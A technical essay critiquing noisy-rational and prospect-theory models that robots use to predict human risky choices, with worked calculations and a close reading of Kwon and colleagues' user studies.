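KL divergence puts a number on how badly the model must do. If a majority takes the worse of two options, the closest permitted prediction is an even split. Substituting one half for each predicted frequency gives

KL = Σ f(a) log(f(a)/½) = ln 2 − H(f)

where H(f) is the entropy of the observed split. When 85% choose the worse option, the entropy is 0.423, and the smallest achievable divergence is 0.693 − 0.423 = 0.270. The unit is the nat, which is what natural logarithms give. In their online cup-stacking study, Kwon and colleagues report a log KL divergence of −1.3 for the noisy-rational model, or about 0.27 nats if the logarithm is natural, which is where a split near 85% would leave it.

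A loss of 0.27 sounds small, but it applies to every choice, and likelihoods multiply. The last column below compares the even split with a model that predicts the observed shares exactly:

| Share choosing the worse option | Smallest KL divergence (nats) | How many times likelier 20 such choices are under the exact model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 5.2 |
| 85% | 0.270 | 223 |
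| 95% | 0.495 | about 20,000 |

With a slight majority for the worse option, the model loses almost nothing. The ceiling becomes expensive when people agree with one another.

A robot does even worse if it plans around only the single most likely action. For every β above zero, the model's most likely action is the better one, but 85% of people choose the worse one. At β = 0, the model gives both actions equal probability, so the robot can only guess between them.

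### One β for easy and close decisions

So far each decision has had its own β. The model is supposed to give each person a single β across many decisions, which creates a second difficulty.

Suppose people take the better option 93% of the time when it is ahead by 20 points. The 93% is the rate of optimal choices that Kwon and colleagues observed when expected rewards were far apart, and the 20 points are invented. The model fits if

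β = ln(0.93/0.07)/20 ≈ 0.13

At a gap of 1 point, the same β predicts that people will choose the better option only 53% of the time. That is sensible if people barely care which option they get when the gap is small. But if 85% take the worse option at that gap, the KL divergence is about 0.32 nats. The ceiling alone accounts for 0.27 nats of this, and the shared β adds about 0.05.

The added divergence grows with the gap between the two options. If 85% of people choose an option that is 4 points worse, a model with β = 0.13 predicts that only 37% will, and the divergence rises to 0.48.

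Refitting β to both sets of choices hardly changes anything. With equal numbers of easy decisions (gap 20, 93% correct) and close ones (gap 1, 15% correct), the best shared value is about 0.12. It predicts 91% correct on the easy decisions and 53% on the close ones. The slope of the log-likelihood weights each prediction error by the gap, so an error on an easy decision affects the fitted β twenty times as much as an equal error on a close one. A researcher could fit this model and get a plausible β without noticing that, in half the decisions, it predicts that most people choose the better option when most choose the worse one.

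If β can differ between the two kinds of decision, as Lerner's proposal would allow, β for the close decisions falls to 0 and the loss returns to the floor. But β = 0 describes people who choose at random. In the close decisions people split 85 to 15, so their choices are nearly as predictable as those at the 20-point gap.

Experiments on games also give evidence against a shared β. Economists extend the noisy-rational model to games through quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995. In this equilibrium, every player responds noisily to the other players' noisy choices. Haile and colleagues report that McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found in 2000 that a single β for both players failed to fit asymmetric games in which each player has two actions, and proposed giving each player a separate β.

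Goeree and colleagues object to the assumption that only the absolute gap matters. An error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in a decision about hundreds of dollars. They discuss an alternative for positive rewards, in which probability is proportional to a power of the reward:

P(a) = R(a)^k / Σ R(a′)^k

With k = 1, the odds of choosing $2 over $1 are 2 to 1, while those of choosing $1,002 over $1,001 are barely better than even. In experiments by Susan Laury and Charles Holt, this rule fitted better when payoffs ranged from several dollars to several hundred. The rule deals with one weakness of a shared β, but it is also monotone for positive k, so it has the same ceiling on the probability of a worse action.

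### Negative β

The fit stops at β = 0 only because the model restricts β to non-negative values. A modeller could drop that restriction. If 85% of people take the sure $100 over the gamble worth $104, a β of about −0.43 per dollar reproduces the split.

The model would then predict that the same people choose a certain $130 over a certain $100 with a probability of only about two in a million. A negative β describes somebody who tries to do badly and does so more reliably as the stakes rise, which is why Goeree and colleagues call violations of monotonicity a weak form of "anti-rationality". A modeller could make β negative only in the decisions where people choose the worse option, but would need to know in advance which decisions those are, and the model was supposed to predict that.

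### Is it "impossible" to model suboptimal people?

The noisy-rational model can represent people who are suboptimal in the ordinary sense. At β = 0.1, for example, it gives the sure $100, which is the worse option, a 40% chance of being chosen. Kwon and colleagues write that with this model it becomes "impossible to model suboptimal humans", which is too strong if taken literally. They themselves describe the model as allowing for people who sometimes behave suboptimally.

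They come closer to the truth in their next sentence, where they write that the nearest the model can get to suboptimal people is to give every action the same probability. That is correct for two options when a majority takes the worse one. It can fail with more options, as in the example of 100, 99 and 0, where the best fit is far from uniform. It would be accurate to say that the model can't make a worse action the most likely one.

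They also attribute the limit to the model not transforming probabilities, but this is only part of the explanation, because transforming rewards can be enough to exceed the limit. If the person values money by its square root, $100 is worth 10, and the gamble is worth 0.8 × √130, or about 9.1. With those values in the same exponential formula and the 80% unchanged, the sure $100 is the more likely choice for every β above zero.

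Other critics make more careful claims. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, say that the model fails to capture systematically suboptimal behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that noise alone can't account for all the ways people fall short of the best action. Both claims are consistent with the arithmetic above, because the model works well for people who err at random in either direction.

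### Changing the rewards instead

The square-root example also illustrates the best defence of the model, which is that the ceiling holds only for a fixed reward function. If the modeller may choose the reward function to fit the data, the ceiling does not limit what the model can match in a single choice.

The construction takes one line. For any observed shares f(a) that are all above zero, and any positive β, set

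U(a) = (1/β) log f(a)

Then exp(βU(a)) = f(a), and the shares add up to 1, so the model reproduces them exactly. If 85% take the sure $100 and β = 0.1 per dollar, the fitted value of the sure money is about $17 higher than that of the gamble. Haile and colleagues point to a more general result that Steven Berry proved in 1994. For any given distribution of the noise and any observed choice probabilities, some set of average values makes the model match those probabilities.

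Economists who follow McFadden accept this because they use choices to find out what people value. But the model then relabels the mistake as a preference instead of predicting it.

Whether that is right depends on where the rewards came from. In their example of a person choosing between routes, Laidlaw and Dragan state explicitly that the model's wrong prediction assumes a known, fixed reward function. This assumption suits a robot that predicts choices from points in a game or minutes on a road, but it is much less suitable for studying a person's wishes, because the rewards are what the researcher wants to find out.

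Expected reward also depends on beliefs, and people can choose sensibly given wrong ones. *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) reports a two-player game with three actions (R, B and Y) in which 88% of choices were B. No quantal response equilibrium with monotone noise can produce that result. If most players choose B, then Y pays more than R, so Y should be more common than R. But once Y is more common than R, Y also pays more than B, so B can't be the most common choice. At the observed frequencies, B and Y both earn 95.2 points on average, so a monotone model would give B at most half of choices.

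Goeree and García-Pola also asked the players what they expected others to do. On average, the players expected B only 52% of the time, R 25% and Y 23%. Given those beliefs, B earns 81.6 points and Y earns 81.2, so B is the best choice. Replacing true expected rewards with believed ones therefore removes the ceiling on B. But at the average beliefs, no single β fits the observed choices. A lead of 0.4 points over Y would produce a split of 88% to 6% only if β were about 6.7. With that β, almost nobody would choose R, which trails by 12.7 points, but 6% of players did. Individual players' beliefs varied, so this calculation exaggerates the misfit, but the noisy-rational formula still seems unlikely to fit well.

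Free values, however, don't predict the next choice. If we know that people act as if the sure $100 were worth $17 more than an 80% chance of $130, we still don't know what they will do with a 95% chance of $130. The square root implies that they will switch to the gamble once the chance of winning passes about 88%, which an experimenter can check. So a modeller who wants to get past the ceiling and still predict new choices needs a fixed rule for turning money and probabilities into values, one that works across many decisions and can rank a worse gamble above a better one.

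## A risk-aware alternative built on cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman proposed cumulative prospect theory in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) to describe how people choose among gambles, not how they should choose. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. Kwon and colleagues use the theory to score each action, and their "risk-aware" model replaces expected reward in the noisy-rational formula with that score.

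### From a list of outcomes to a probability

The model starts with a list for each action, containing the possible rewards R₁, …, R_K and their probabilities p₁, …, p_K. For the gamble from earlier, the list is $130 with probability 0.8 and $0 with probability 0.2. The noisy-rational model averages this list straight away. The risk-aware model first transforms the rewards:

v(R) = R^a if R ≥ 0

v(R) = −λ(−R)^b if R < 0

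Zero is the reference point, and the exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1. When a is below 1, each extra dollar of gain adds less value than the one before, which favours safe gains over risky ones. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab post, an extra $10,000 feels smaller on top of $1 million than on top of $1. When b is below 1, each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, which makes people more willing to risk a large loss to escape a smaller but certain one. The number λ sets how much losses matter relative to gains, so people with λ above 1 are loss-averse and people with λ below 1 care more about gains.

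Next come the probabilities. The model uses one weighting function for gains and another for losses:

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

w⁻(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

As γ falls from 1 to moderately lower values, people overweight small chances of winning and underweight large ones by more. The parameter δ does the same for losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69, the functions give these weights:

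| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| 80% | 60.7% | 66.9% |
| 95% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 94.5% |

The model doesn't apply these functions to each outcome separately. It ranks the outcomes from best to worst, so that R₁ is the largest, and applies the functions to cumulative probabilities. The weight of a gain is the weighted chance of doing at least that well minus the weighted chance of doing better:

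πᵢ = w⁺(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w⁺(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)

The weight of a loss runs from the other end, as the weighted chance of doing at least that badly minus the weighted chance of doing worse:

πᵢ = w⁻(pᵢ + … + p_K) − w⁻(pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_K)

An outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability, which economists call rank dependence. For example, a lottery might offer a 40% chance of $31, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. At γ = 0.61, the weights are 0.370, 0.164 and 0.466. If the $31 prize drops to $22, the $24 prize becomes the best one, and its weight nearly doubles to 0.318, although its probability is still 30%.

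Cumulative prospect theory ranks outcomes to fix a fault in Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory of 1979, which weighted each probability separately. A 10% chance of $100 gets a weight of 0.186. If the lottery pays $100 with probability 5% and $99 with probability 5%, separate weighting gives each prize a weight of 0.132, for a total of 0.263, so the second lottery scores higher even though it is worse. With cumulative weighting, the two prizes together still get 0.186.

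Kwon and colleagues then divide each weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1:

π̄ᵢ = πᵢ / Σ πⱼ

This changes nothing when an action has only gains or only losses, because the weights already add up to 1. They need not do so when an action has both, and Tversky and Kahneman left them as they were. The last two steps compute the score of each action and put it into the softmax. With c for an action, since a and b are now exponents,

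V(c) = Σ π̄ᵢ v(Rᵢ)

P(c) = exp(βV(c)) / Σ exp(βV(c′))

### The noisy-rational model as a special case

The risk-aware model reduces to the noisy-rational model when a, b, λ, γ and δ all equal 1. If a, b and λ equal 1, then v(R) = R. If γ and δ also equal 1, then w(p) = p / (p + 1 − p) = p, so subtracting one cumulative probability from the next gives back the original pᵢ, and the score is the expected reward.

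The risk-aware model includes the noisy-rational model as a special case, so its best fit to a set of choices can't be worse. A better fit is therefore weak evidence that people weigh risks the way the risk-aware model describes. A more informative test is how well each model predicts choices that weren't used to fit it.

The risk-aware model keeps some of the noisy-rational model's limits. The ceiling now applies to scores, so a worse action can exceed its old limit only when V is higher for it than for a better action. This never happens when rewards are guaranteed, provided a, b and λ are above zero. If most people took a guaranteed $100 over a guaranteed $130, neither model could predict it. The risk-aware model also still satisfies IIA, because an action's score depends only on its own outcomes, so the bus and decoy problems remain.

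### The 1992 estimates

The usual parameter values come from an experiment with 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford who had no special training in decision theory. In three one-hour sessions, a computer showed each student a series of gambles, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, along with each gamble's expected value and seven sure amounts. The student chose between the gamble and each sure amount, then did the same with seven more closely spaced amounts. The gamble's cash value was the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest amount rejected. The students did this for 28 gambles with gains and 28 with losses, and answered eight more problems that measured loss aversion.

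Tversky and Kahneman fitted the parameters separately for each student. The medians were 0.88 for both a and b, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ.

The pattern is visible in the raw choices. When the chance of winning was at least 50%, 88% of choices were risk-averse, meaning the student valued the gamble below its expected reward. When the chance was 10% or less, 78% were risk-seeking. For losses, both results reversed, with 87% of choices risk-seeking at high probabilities and 80% risk-averse at low ones. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

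These measurements were noisy. When students valued the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. They were also paid a flat $25 whatever they chose. An experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in Beijing gives some reassurance about the flat payment. Students there could earn about three times their monthly income in one session, and on average they still valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected reward. But they showed little risk aversion at moderate and high probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to the experiment's use of selling prices, which people tend to set high.

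### One set of numbers for opposite attitudes to risk

With the 1992 median parameters, the sure $100 scores 100^0.88 ≈ 57.5. The $130 prize is worth 130^0.88 ≈ 72.5, and its 80% chance has a weight of 0.607, so the gamble scores 0.607 × 72.5 ≈ 44.0, well below the sure $100.

A choice from a maze game that Kwon and colleagues ran goes the other way. Players could collect a sure 2 points or take a 5% chance of 25 points, and 12 of 17 took the gamble. Its expected reward is only 1.25. The sure points score 2^0.88 ≈ 1.84. The prize is worth 25^0.88 ≈ 17.0 and has a weight of 0.132, so the gamble scores about 2.24. The last row below turns the $100 choice into losses, which reverses the preference again:

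| Choice | Expected rewards | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $100, or 80% chance of $130 | 100 and 104 | **57.5** and 44.0 |
| Sure 2, or 5% chance of 25 | 2 and 1.25 | 1.84 and **2.24** |
| Sure loss of $100, or 80% chance of losing $130 | −100 and −104 | −129.5 and **−109.1** |

In every row, the option with the higher score has the lower expected reward. With the same parameters, the model predicts risk aversion in the first row and risk seeking in the other two.

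The result in the first row comes mostly from the probability weights. With γ = 1 and the other medians unchanged, the gamble would score 58.0 and narrowly beat the sure money. With a = 1 and γ = 0.61, the gamble would score 79 against 100 for the sure money. The square-root rule from earlier predicts that people will take the gamble once the chance of $130 passes about 88%. The 1992 medians put the switch at about 95%, so an experimenter could test the two rules by offering a 92% chance.

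Converting scores into probabilities still requires a β. At β = 0.1 per unit of score, the model predicts that 79% of people will take the sure $100, compared with 40% under the noisy-rational model at β = 0.1 per dollar. But with the same β, it predicts that only 51% will take the long shot at 25. Matching the 12 players out of 17 who took it requires a β of about 2.2. If the points were dollars, the model with that β would predict that almost everyone takes the sure $100. Better scores correct the ranking of the options, but they don't solve the problem of using a single β.

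### How far to trust the medians

The median values of the parameters, each taken separately, may not describe any actual person when combined. They imply that people will accept a 50% chance of losing $100 only if it comes with a 50% chance of winning at least $274. The students in the same experiment asked for $202. For losses from $25 to $150, the students asked for between 1.87 and 2.44 times the loss, while the medians imply 2.74 times at every stake.

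Later work also tends to find less loss aversion. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) summarises a meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues, which puts λ below 2.25 but above the earlier pooled estimates. One of those earlier estimates, pooled from 17 studies of financial lotteries, was 1.31. At that value, with the other medians unchanged, people would accept the even bet for a possible gain of $148. A robot using 2.25 would predict far more cautious human choices than one using 1.31. Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the parameters to their own participants' choices.

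### What the modeller has to know

The risk-aware model has five parameters besides β, and Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with little data could overfit. One decision between two options yields one number, such as the 85% who chose the safe option, and infinitely many combinations of the six parameters reproduce it. Decisions that involve only gains provide no information about b, λ or δ. A modeller can fix some parameters at published values, but the doubts about those values then apply to the model too.

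The modeller also has to know the rewards and probabilities that the person faces. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn these from experience, for example by counting how often a tower of cups falls over, which gives the true frequency. If the person is mistaken about that frequency, the weighting function's fitted γ will partly reflect the mistake and may not carry over to a task that the person understands better.

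The reference point is harder to determine. Suppose someone was counting on $130 and regards anything less as a loss. The sure $100 becomes a loss of $30 and scores −44.9. The gamble becomes a 20% chance of losing $130 and, with Tversky and Kahneman's weights, scores −41.9. The person now gambles, although the dollar amounts and probabilities haven't changed. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that no formal theory of this kind of framing was available. Kwon and colleagues set the reference point at a reward of zero, which seems natural for points in a game but much less so for a driver who expected to get home by a certain time.

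Some of the permitted parameter values give unreasonable results. Kwon and colleagues allow γ anywhere between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2, a 10% chance of winning has a weight of 0.058 and a 50% chance has a weight of 0.054, so improving the odds makes a gamble look worse. If the exponents a and b differ, the ratio between the pain of losing $100 and the pleasure of winning it also depends on the unit of money. The ratio is λ × 100^(b − a) when the modeller counts in dollars, so with a = 0.8, b = 0.9 and λ = 2.25, it is 3.6 in dollars but 5.7 in cents.

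Worse, the normalising step can raise a gamble's score when a loss replaces a gain. With the 1992 medians, an even chance of winning $100 or $1 scores 24.8. If the $1 gain becomes a $1 loss, the raw weights are 0.421 and 0.454. These add up to only 0.875, so dividing by the total raises the weight on the $100 prize from 0.421 to 0.481, and the score rises to 26.5. The model therefore predicts that people would prefer the gamble with the loss. Without normalisation, that gamble scores 23.2, lower than the one with only gains. The step had no effect in the cup-stacking study, where every outcome was zero or a gain, but anyone applying the model to mixtures of gains and losses would do better to leave it out.

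### Do the weights really depend on rank?

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested the ranking step directly. They used lotteries with three prizes, X, Y and Z, added a few dollars to Y, and measured how much of Z people would give up in return. That amount depends on how heavily people weight Y relative to Z. Moving X from just above Y to just below it changes only Y's rank in this trade. If rank matters, people should suddenly give up more of Z.

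In one of their lotteries, X has a 40% chance, and Y = $24 and Z = $18 each have a 30% chance. With the 1992 median parameters, cumulative prospect theory predicts that people will give up about $1.70 of Z in exchange for $5 more in Y when X is $31, and about $3.20 when X is $22. They actually gave up $4.34 and $4.32. Across all the lotteries, changing X altered the amount people gave up by at most 3%, while standard versions of the theory predicted changes of 22% to 46%.

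A straight-line weighting function would also produce this result, because rank makes no difference when weights equal probabilities. To check for this, Bernheim and Sprenger varied the probabilities and kept the ranks fixed. People's responses implied a clearly curved function, with an average slope about 19% lower between probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. People seemed to distort probabilities without regard to rank, as in the original 1979 version of prospect theory.

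That theory failed another test, however. It predicts that splitting one prize into two nearly equal ones makes a lottery more attractive, but people valued the split lottery less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike complexity and will pay for a lottery with fewer outcomes.

Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, objected that the experiment had captured heuristics rather than preferences. For example, people may ignore X because it is the same before and after the trade. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, responded with seven new versions of the experiment and 697 participants. They trained people on the probabilities, cut the number of decisions in most versions, and multiplied the stakes by up to sixteen, although the largest stakes were hypothetical.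 In some tasks they changed X by a dollar so that there was no common prize to ignore.

An added case sets X at only $3, below both other prizes. The 1992 medians predict that people will give up about $9.40 of Z in this case. In the version closest to the original experiment, people gave up $4.25, compared with $4.27 when X was the middle prize and $4.35 when it was the largest. Individual versions of the experiment showed differences of up to about 20%, but some were in the opposite direction to the prediction.

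In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, Wakker (2023) disputes both the findings and their novelty. Wakker adds in an online appendix that the main experiment tested for rank dependence where researchers already knew it to be weak. Bernheim and Sprenger replied in 2023, and Wakker (2024) rejects that reply as based on fallacies and miscitations.

Wakker's point about location doesn't make the standard formula any better at predicting choices. The 1992 function predicts that the weight on Y nearly doubles in these lotteries, so if rank dependence is weak there, the function has the wrong shape in that region. The heuristics objection is a stronger defence of the theory, but a robot still has to predict the choices people make by heuristic.

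The worked examples don't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because the 1979 and 1992 theories give the same score to a gamble that has one prize and otherwise pays nothing. The cup-stacking task has this form, since the tower either stands or falls. The dispute matters once an action has three or more distinct outcomes, as when a driver who runs a yellow light may get through, get a ticket or hit another car. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that their weights would be accurate in detail, and suspected that the weights would vary with the number and spacing of the outcomes.

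### Simpler ways to represent risk

A modeller who wants fewer parameters can keep the true probabilities and curve only the rewards. This is expected utility theory, and with a single exponent a it adds one parameter to the noisy-rational model. The sure $100 is the likelier choice when a is below about 0.85, but the 5% chance of 25 is likelier than the sure 2 only when a is above about 1.19, so no single exponent predicts both choices. A more complicated curve could bend one way for small prizes and the other way for large ones, but it would predict that attitudes to risk change when every prize grows by the same factor. Tversky and Kahneman found that these attitudes stayed nearly the same.

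Finance offers another approach, coherent risk measures, which are scoring rules that meet four conditions. An action that pays at least as much as another in every circumstance must score at least as high. Adding a sure dollar must raise the score by a dollar, and doubling every reward must double the score. Combining two gambles must never score worse than the two scores added together, so the rule never penalises diversification. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) brought these measures into reward inference in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*. Their method infers both a person's goals and their attitude to risk from demonstrations.

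One common coherent measure averages only the worst outcomes, for example the worst half. In the worst half of the $130 gamble, $0 has two-fifths of the probability and $130 has three-fifths, so the gamble scores $78, less than the sure $100. The measure's single parameter is the fraction of the probability it averages over. The sure $100 scores higher whenever that fraction is below about 87%, and at 100% the measure equals the expected reward.

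However, the average of the worst outcomes can never exceed the average of all outcomes. The 5% chance of 25 scores at most 1.25, so this measure always ranks it below the sure 2. It also always ranks an 80% chance of losing $130 below a sure loss of $100. The measure suits people who are always cautious, and it needs less data to fit than the full prospect-theory model. For a group that buys both insurance and lottery tickets, the modeller needs something like the probability weights, even if the ranking step turns out to be wrong.

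## User studies comparing the two models

Kwon and colleagues compared the noisy-rational and risk-aware models in a driving survey, a cup-stacking task and a maze game. In all three, majorities chose actions with lower expected rewards, which the noisy-rational model can't predict. The experiments are much less informative about whether the risk-aware model is right, because the maze game was the only one in which the researchers scored the models on choices they hadn't used for fitting.

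### Stopping at a yellow light

For the driving survey, Kwon and colleagues recruited 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants imagined they were returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a different fine. A self-driving car waiting to turn left across their path would need to predict whether they would stop.

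Each participant answered several versions of the question. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. Some versions gave no information about this chance, some stated it, and some described what had happened to earlier cars (for example, the light turned red for 19 of the 380 cars that accelerated). Participants had eight seconds to answer in one round and as long as they liked in the next.

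Accelerating costs $25 on average when the light turns red 5% of the time, and $475 when it turns red 95% of the time. Accelerating was the better choice at 5% and stopping was better at 95%, so if the late fine was the same in both cases, it would have to be between $25 and $475. The paper doesn't state the fine, so readers can't calculate the difference in value between accelerating and stopping.

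Most participants stopped in every version, including those where accelerating was better. When the expected rewards were far apart, 93% of their answers were optimal, so they weren't simply answering carelessly.

In a 2021 version of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, between 55% and 80% of participants stopped in each of the eight versions of the study that provided information about the light. If each of 30 people were equally likely to stop or accelerate, 17 or more would stop about 29% of the time, so the smallest majorities could easily be luck. The chance that 24 or more would stop is only about 0.07%.

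These shares also suggest that participants paid surprisingly little attention to the probabilities. The shares for any 5% version and any 95% version differ by at most 25 percentage points, and at least a fifth of participants accelerated even when they faced a 95% chance of a $500 ticket. Either a habit of stopping at yellow lights or a fear of crashing, which the fines leave out, could explain much of this without assuming that people distort probabilities.

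Kwon and colleagues explain the result differently. Their fitted risk-aware model overweights the chance of a red light and undervalues the reward for accelerating in the 5% versions, but barely changes either in the 95% versions. They appear to have fitted the two kinds of version separately, which loses the theory's main advantage of explaining both cautious and bold choices with a single set of parameters.

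### A stable tower or an unstable one

In the cup-stacking task, a person and a robot arm build a tower from five cups. A stable tower never falls and earns 20 points. An unstable tower takes less work and earns 105 points if it stands, but it falls 80% of the time and then earns nothing. Its expected reward is therefore 21 points, one more than the stable tower's.

Kwon and colleagues first tested this online with 50 people, 14 from Stanford and 36 from Mechanical Turk. Participants read the rewards but had to judge the probabilities from videos of five stable towers, all of which stood, and five unstable ones, only one of which stood. Afterwards, 84% chose the stable tower. If each person were equally likely to choose either tower, a majority that large would occur less than once in a million surveys, so noise around the expected number of points does not plausibly explain the result.

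Risk aversion is one explanation, but a mistaken belief about the odds is another. The unstable tower has the higher expected reward only if its chance of standing is above 20/105, or about 19%, and the true chance is 20%. Someone who watched four of five towers fall and guessed that the chance was 15% would maximise expected points by choosing the stable tower. The five examples in the videos are far too few to distinguish 15% from 20%.

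The mistake, if it is one, loses the person only one point out of 21 on average. The two options are nearly tied for that person, but a robot about to reach for a cup still has to predict which one the person will take.

### Fitting and scoring on the same choices

Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy by the logarithm of the KL divergence, so lower scores are better:

| Study | Noisy-rational | Risk-aware |
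|---|---|---|
| Driving, all versions | −3.3 | −5.7 |
| Cup stacking, online | −1.3 | −8.7 |

In the driving study, the whole advantage came from the versions where the light rarely turned red. When it usually turned red, the two models did about equally well.

These scores measure how closely each model can match the choices it was fitted to. If the logarithms are natural, the noisy-rational model's −1.3 for the towers is about the best score its ceiling allows. The risk-aware model has six adjustable parameters to match a single share.

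A score of −8.7 corresponds to a prediction within about 0.7 percentage points of the observed 84%. But the share observed in a survey of 50 people can easily differ from the true share in the population by 5 points. Someone who knew the true share exactly and used it to predict the choices of a new group of 50 would score only about −5.9 on average. The risk-aware model scored better than that because the researchers had fitted it to the same group whose choices it was predicting.

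Only the risk-aware model can represent a majority for the worse option, and the researchers could have established this without any participants. They came close to doing so in a follow-up to the driving study. They kept the chance of a red light at 95%, where stopping is better, and invented drivers who accelerated more or less often. The risk-aware model matched the reckless drivers too, while the noisy-rational model did not. This shows that the risk-aware model's advantage isn't limited to cautious people, but also that the model would have fitted well if the participants had behaved in the opposite way.

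The significance tests provide less evidence than they seem to. For the online cup study, Kwon and colleagues report t(29) = −13.1 with p < .001. A paired test with 29 degrees of freedom compares 30 pairs, but the study had 50 participants. The test appears to compare pairs of parameter samples instead. According to a footnote, the researchers drew 30 samples of each model's parameters using the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which draws random parameter values and favours those that fit the data well.

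The driving study's t(239) fits the same explanation, because the study used eight versions with 30 samples for each. It also had 30 participants, so the 239 could instead come from counting participants, but the researchers calculated the divergence from the group's overall shares, not from each person's answers. If the tests do count samples, drawing 3,000 instead of 30 would make the t statistic about ten times larger without adding any participants. A small p-value would then show that one model reliably fits these shares better, but not how well the result would hold for other people.

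### The usual parameters favour the unstable tower

A fairer test would use parameters from earlier research. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, 20 certain points score 20^0.88 ≈ 14.0. The 105-point prize is worth 105^0.88 ≈ 60.1, and its 20% chance has a weight of 0.261, so the unstable tower scores about 15.7. For any β above zero, the model would predict that most people build the unstable tower, which is the same mistake the noisy-rational model makes.

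The probability weights cause this by inflating the 20% chance to 26%, which makes the unstable tower more attractive. Without the weights, and with the same exponent of 0.88, the unstable tower would score only 12.0, less than the stable one. The stable tower becomes the more likely choice when the exponent is below about 0.97 with undistorted probabilities, or below about 0.81 with the 1992 weights.

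So the risk-aware model's success in this task depends on fitting its parameters to the participants. The result also doesn't particularly support prospect theory over simpler models of risk aversion. A model with true probabilities, one exponent for rewards and a suitable β could reproduce the 84% exactly, for example with an exponent of 0.88 and a β of about 0.85.

### Ten people and a robot arm

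Kwon and colleagues tested whether better predictions help a robot work with people. They invited ten members of the Stanford community to stack cups with a Fetch robot, which has a seven-jointed arm. Six of them had used the robot before. Each person built ten practice towers, five with a robot that used the noisy-rational model and five with one that used the risk-aware model. They then built one more tower with each robot, in an order that varied between participants.

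The robot using the noisy-rational model predicted that people would build the unstable tower and reached for the cup required for that plan. But people built the stable tower in 75% of trials, so the robot often reached for the cup they wanted and had to change its plan. The robot using the risk-aware model predicted that people would build the stable tower and usually stayed out of their way.

People finished faster with the risk-aware robot (t(9) = 2.89). Its arm also travelled a shorter distance, which the researchers used as a measure of safety because interference forced the robot into longer movements. They report t(9) = 2.24 and p < .05 for distance, but that t-value gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.052. The time difference is more convincing, with a p-value of about 0.018. The degrees of freedom in these tests do match the number of people.

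The participants also rated the risk-aware robot as more efficient. They tended to prefer working with it and to rate it as more enjoyable and better at understanding people, but these differences were not significant at the 5% level. One participant complained that the other robot "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

The experiment is good evidence that a robot works better with people when it correctly predicts what they will do, though ten people is a small sample. It is much weaker evidence that the robot needs prospect theory to make the prediction. A robot told only to expect the stable tower, because 84% of the online participants chose it, would have reached for the same cups, and the experiment did not test one. To show that the theory itself is useful, researchers would need to change the rewards or the probabilities and see whether the robot could predict the new choices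 without new data.

People in the laboratory also learned the probabilities from their own practice towers. Someone who built five unstable towers had about a one in three chance of seeing all five fall. Anyone who saw that could reasonably conclude that the unstable tower had almost no chance of standing, whatever their attitude to risk.

### A maze for fitting and a maze for testing

The maze game is the paper's best test of the two models, because Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to a player's choices in one maze and used it to predict the same player's choices in another. A model that captured only details specific to the first maze would predict poorly in the second.

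Seventeen people played both mazes. Each maze had two versions with the same walls but different rewards. Players could see both sets of rewards and knew they had a 95% chance of being in the first version and a 5% chance of being in the second. They had two minutes to reach one of two goals by a route of the minimum length. The researchers put large rewards and penalties in the unlikely version to see when people would seek or avoid risk.

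The risk-aware model gave the players' test routes a higher likelihood overall, and the difference was significant at the 5% level in a test that compared the two models for each player. This is stronger evidence than the survey results, because the model's extra parameters could have made its predictions worse.

The test maze also produced suboptimal choices in both directions. At one fork, 12 of the 17 players took the long shot at 25 points described earlier. At another, players could take a road worth 1.6 points in the likely version and −8.4 in the unlikely one, for an expected reward of 1.10. The other road was worth 0.9 or 1, for an expected reward of only 0.905, but 15 of 17 players took it. If we treat each fork as a separate choice and leave out the normalising step, the 1992 medians predict the majority at both forks but fail for the towers:

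| Choice | Score of safer option | Score of riskier option | Most people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points, or a 20% chance of 105 | 14.0 | **15.7** | Safer |
| 2 points, or a 5% chance of 25 | 1.84 | **2.24** | Riskier |
| 0.9 or 1 points, or 1.6 with a 5% chance of −8.4 | **0.92** | −0.43 | Safer |

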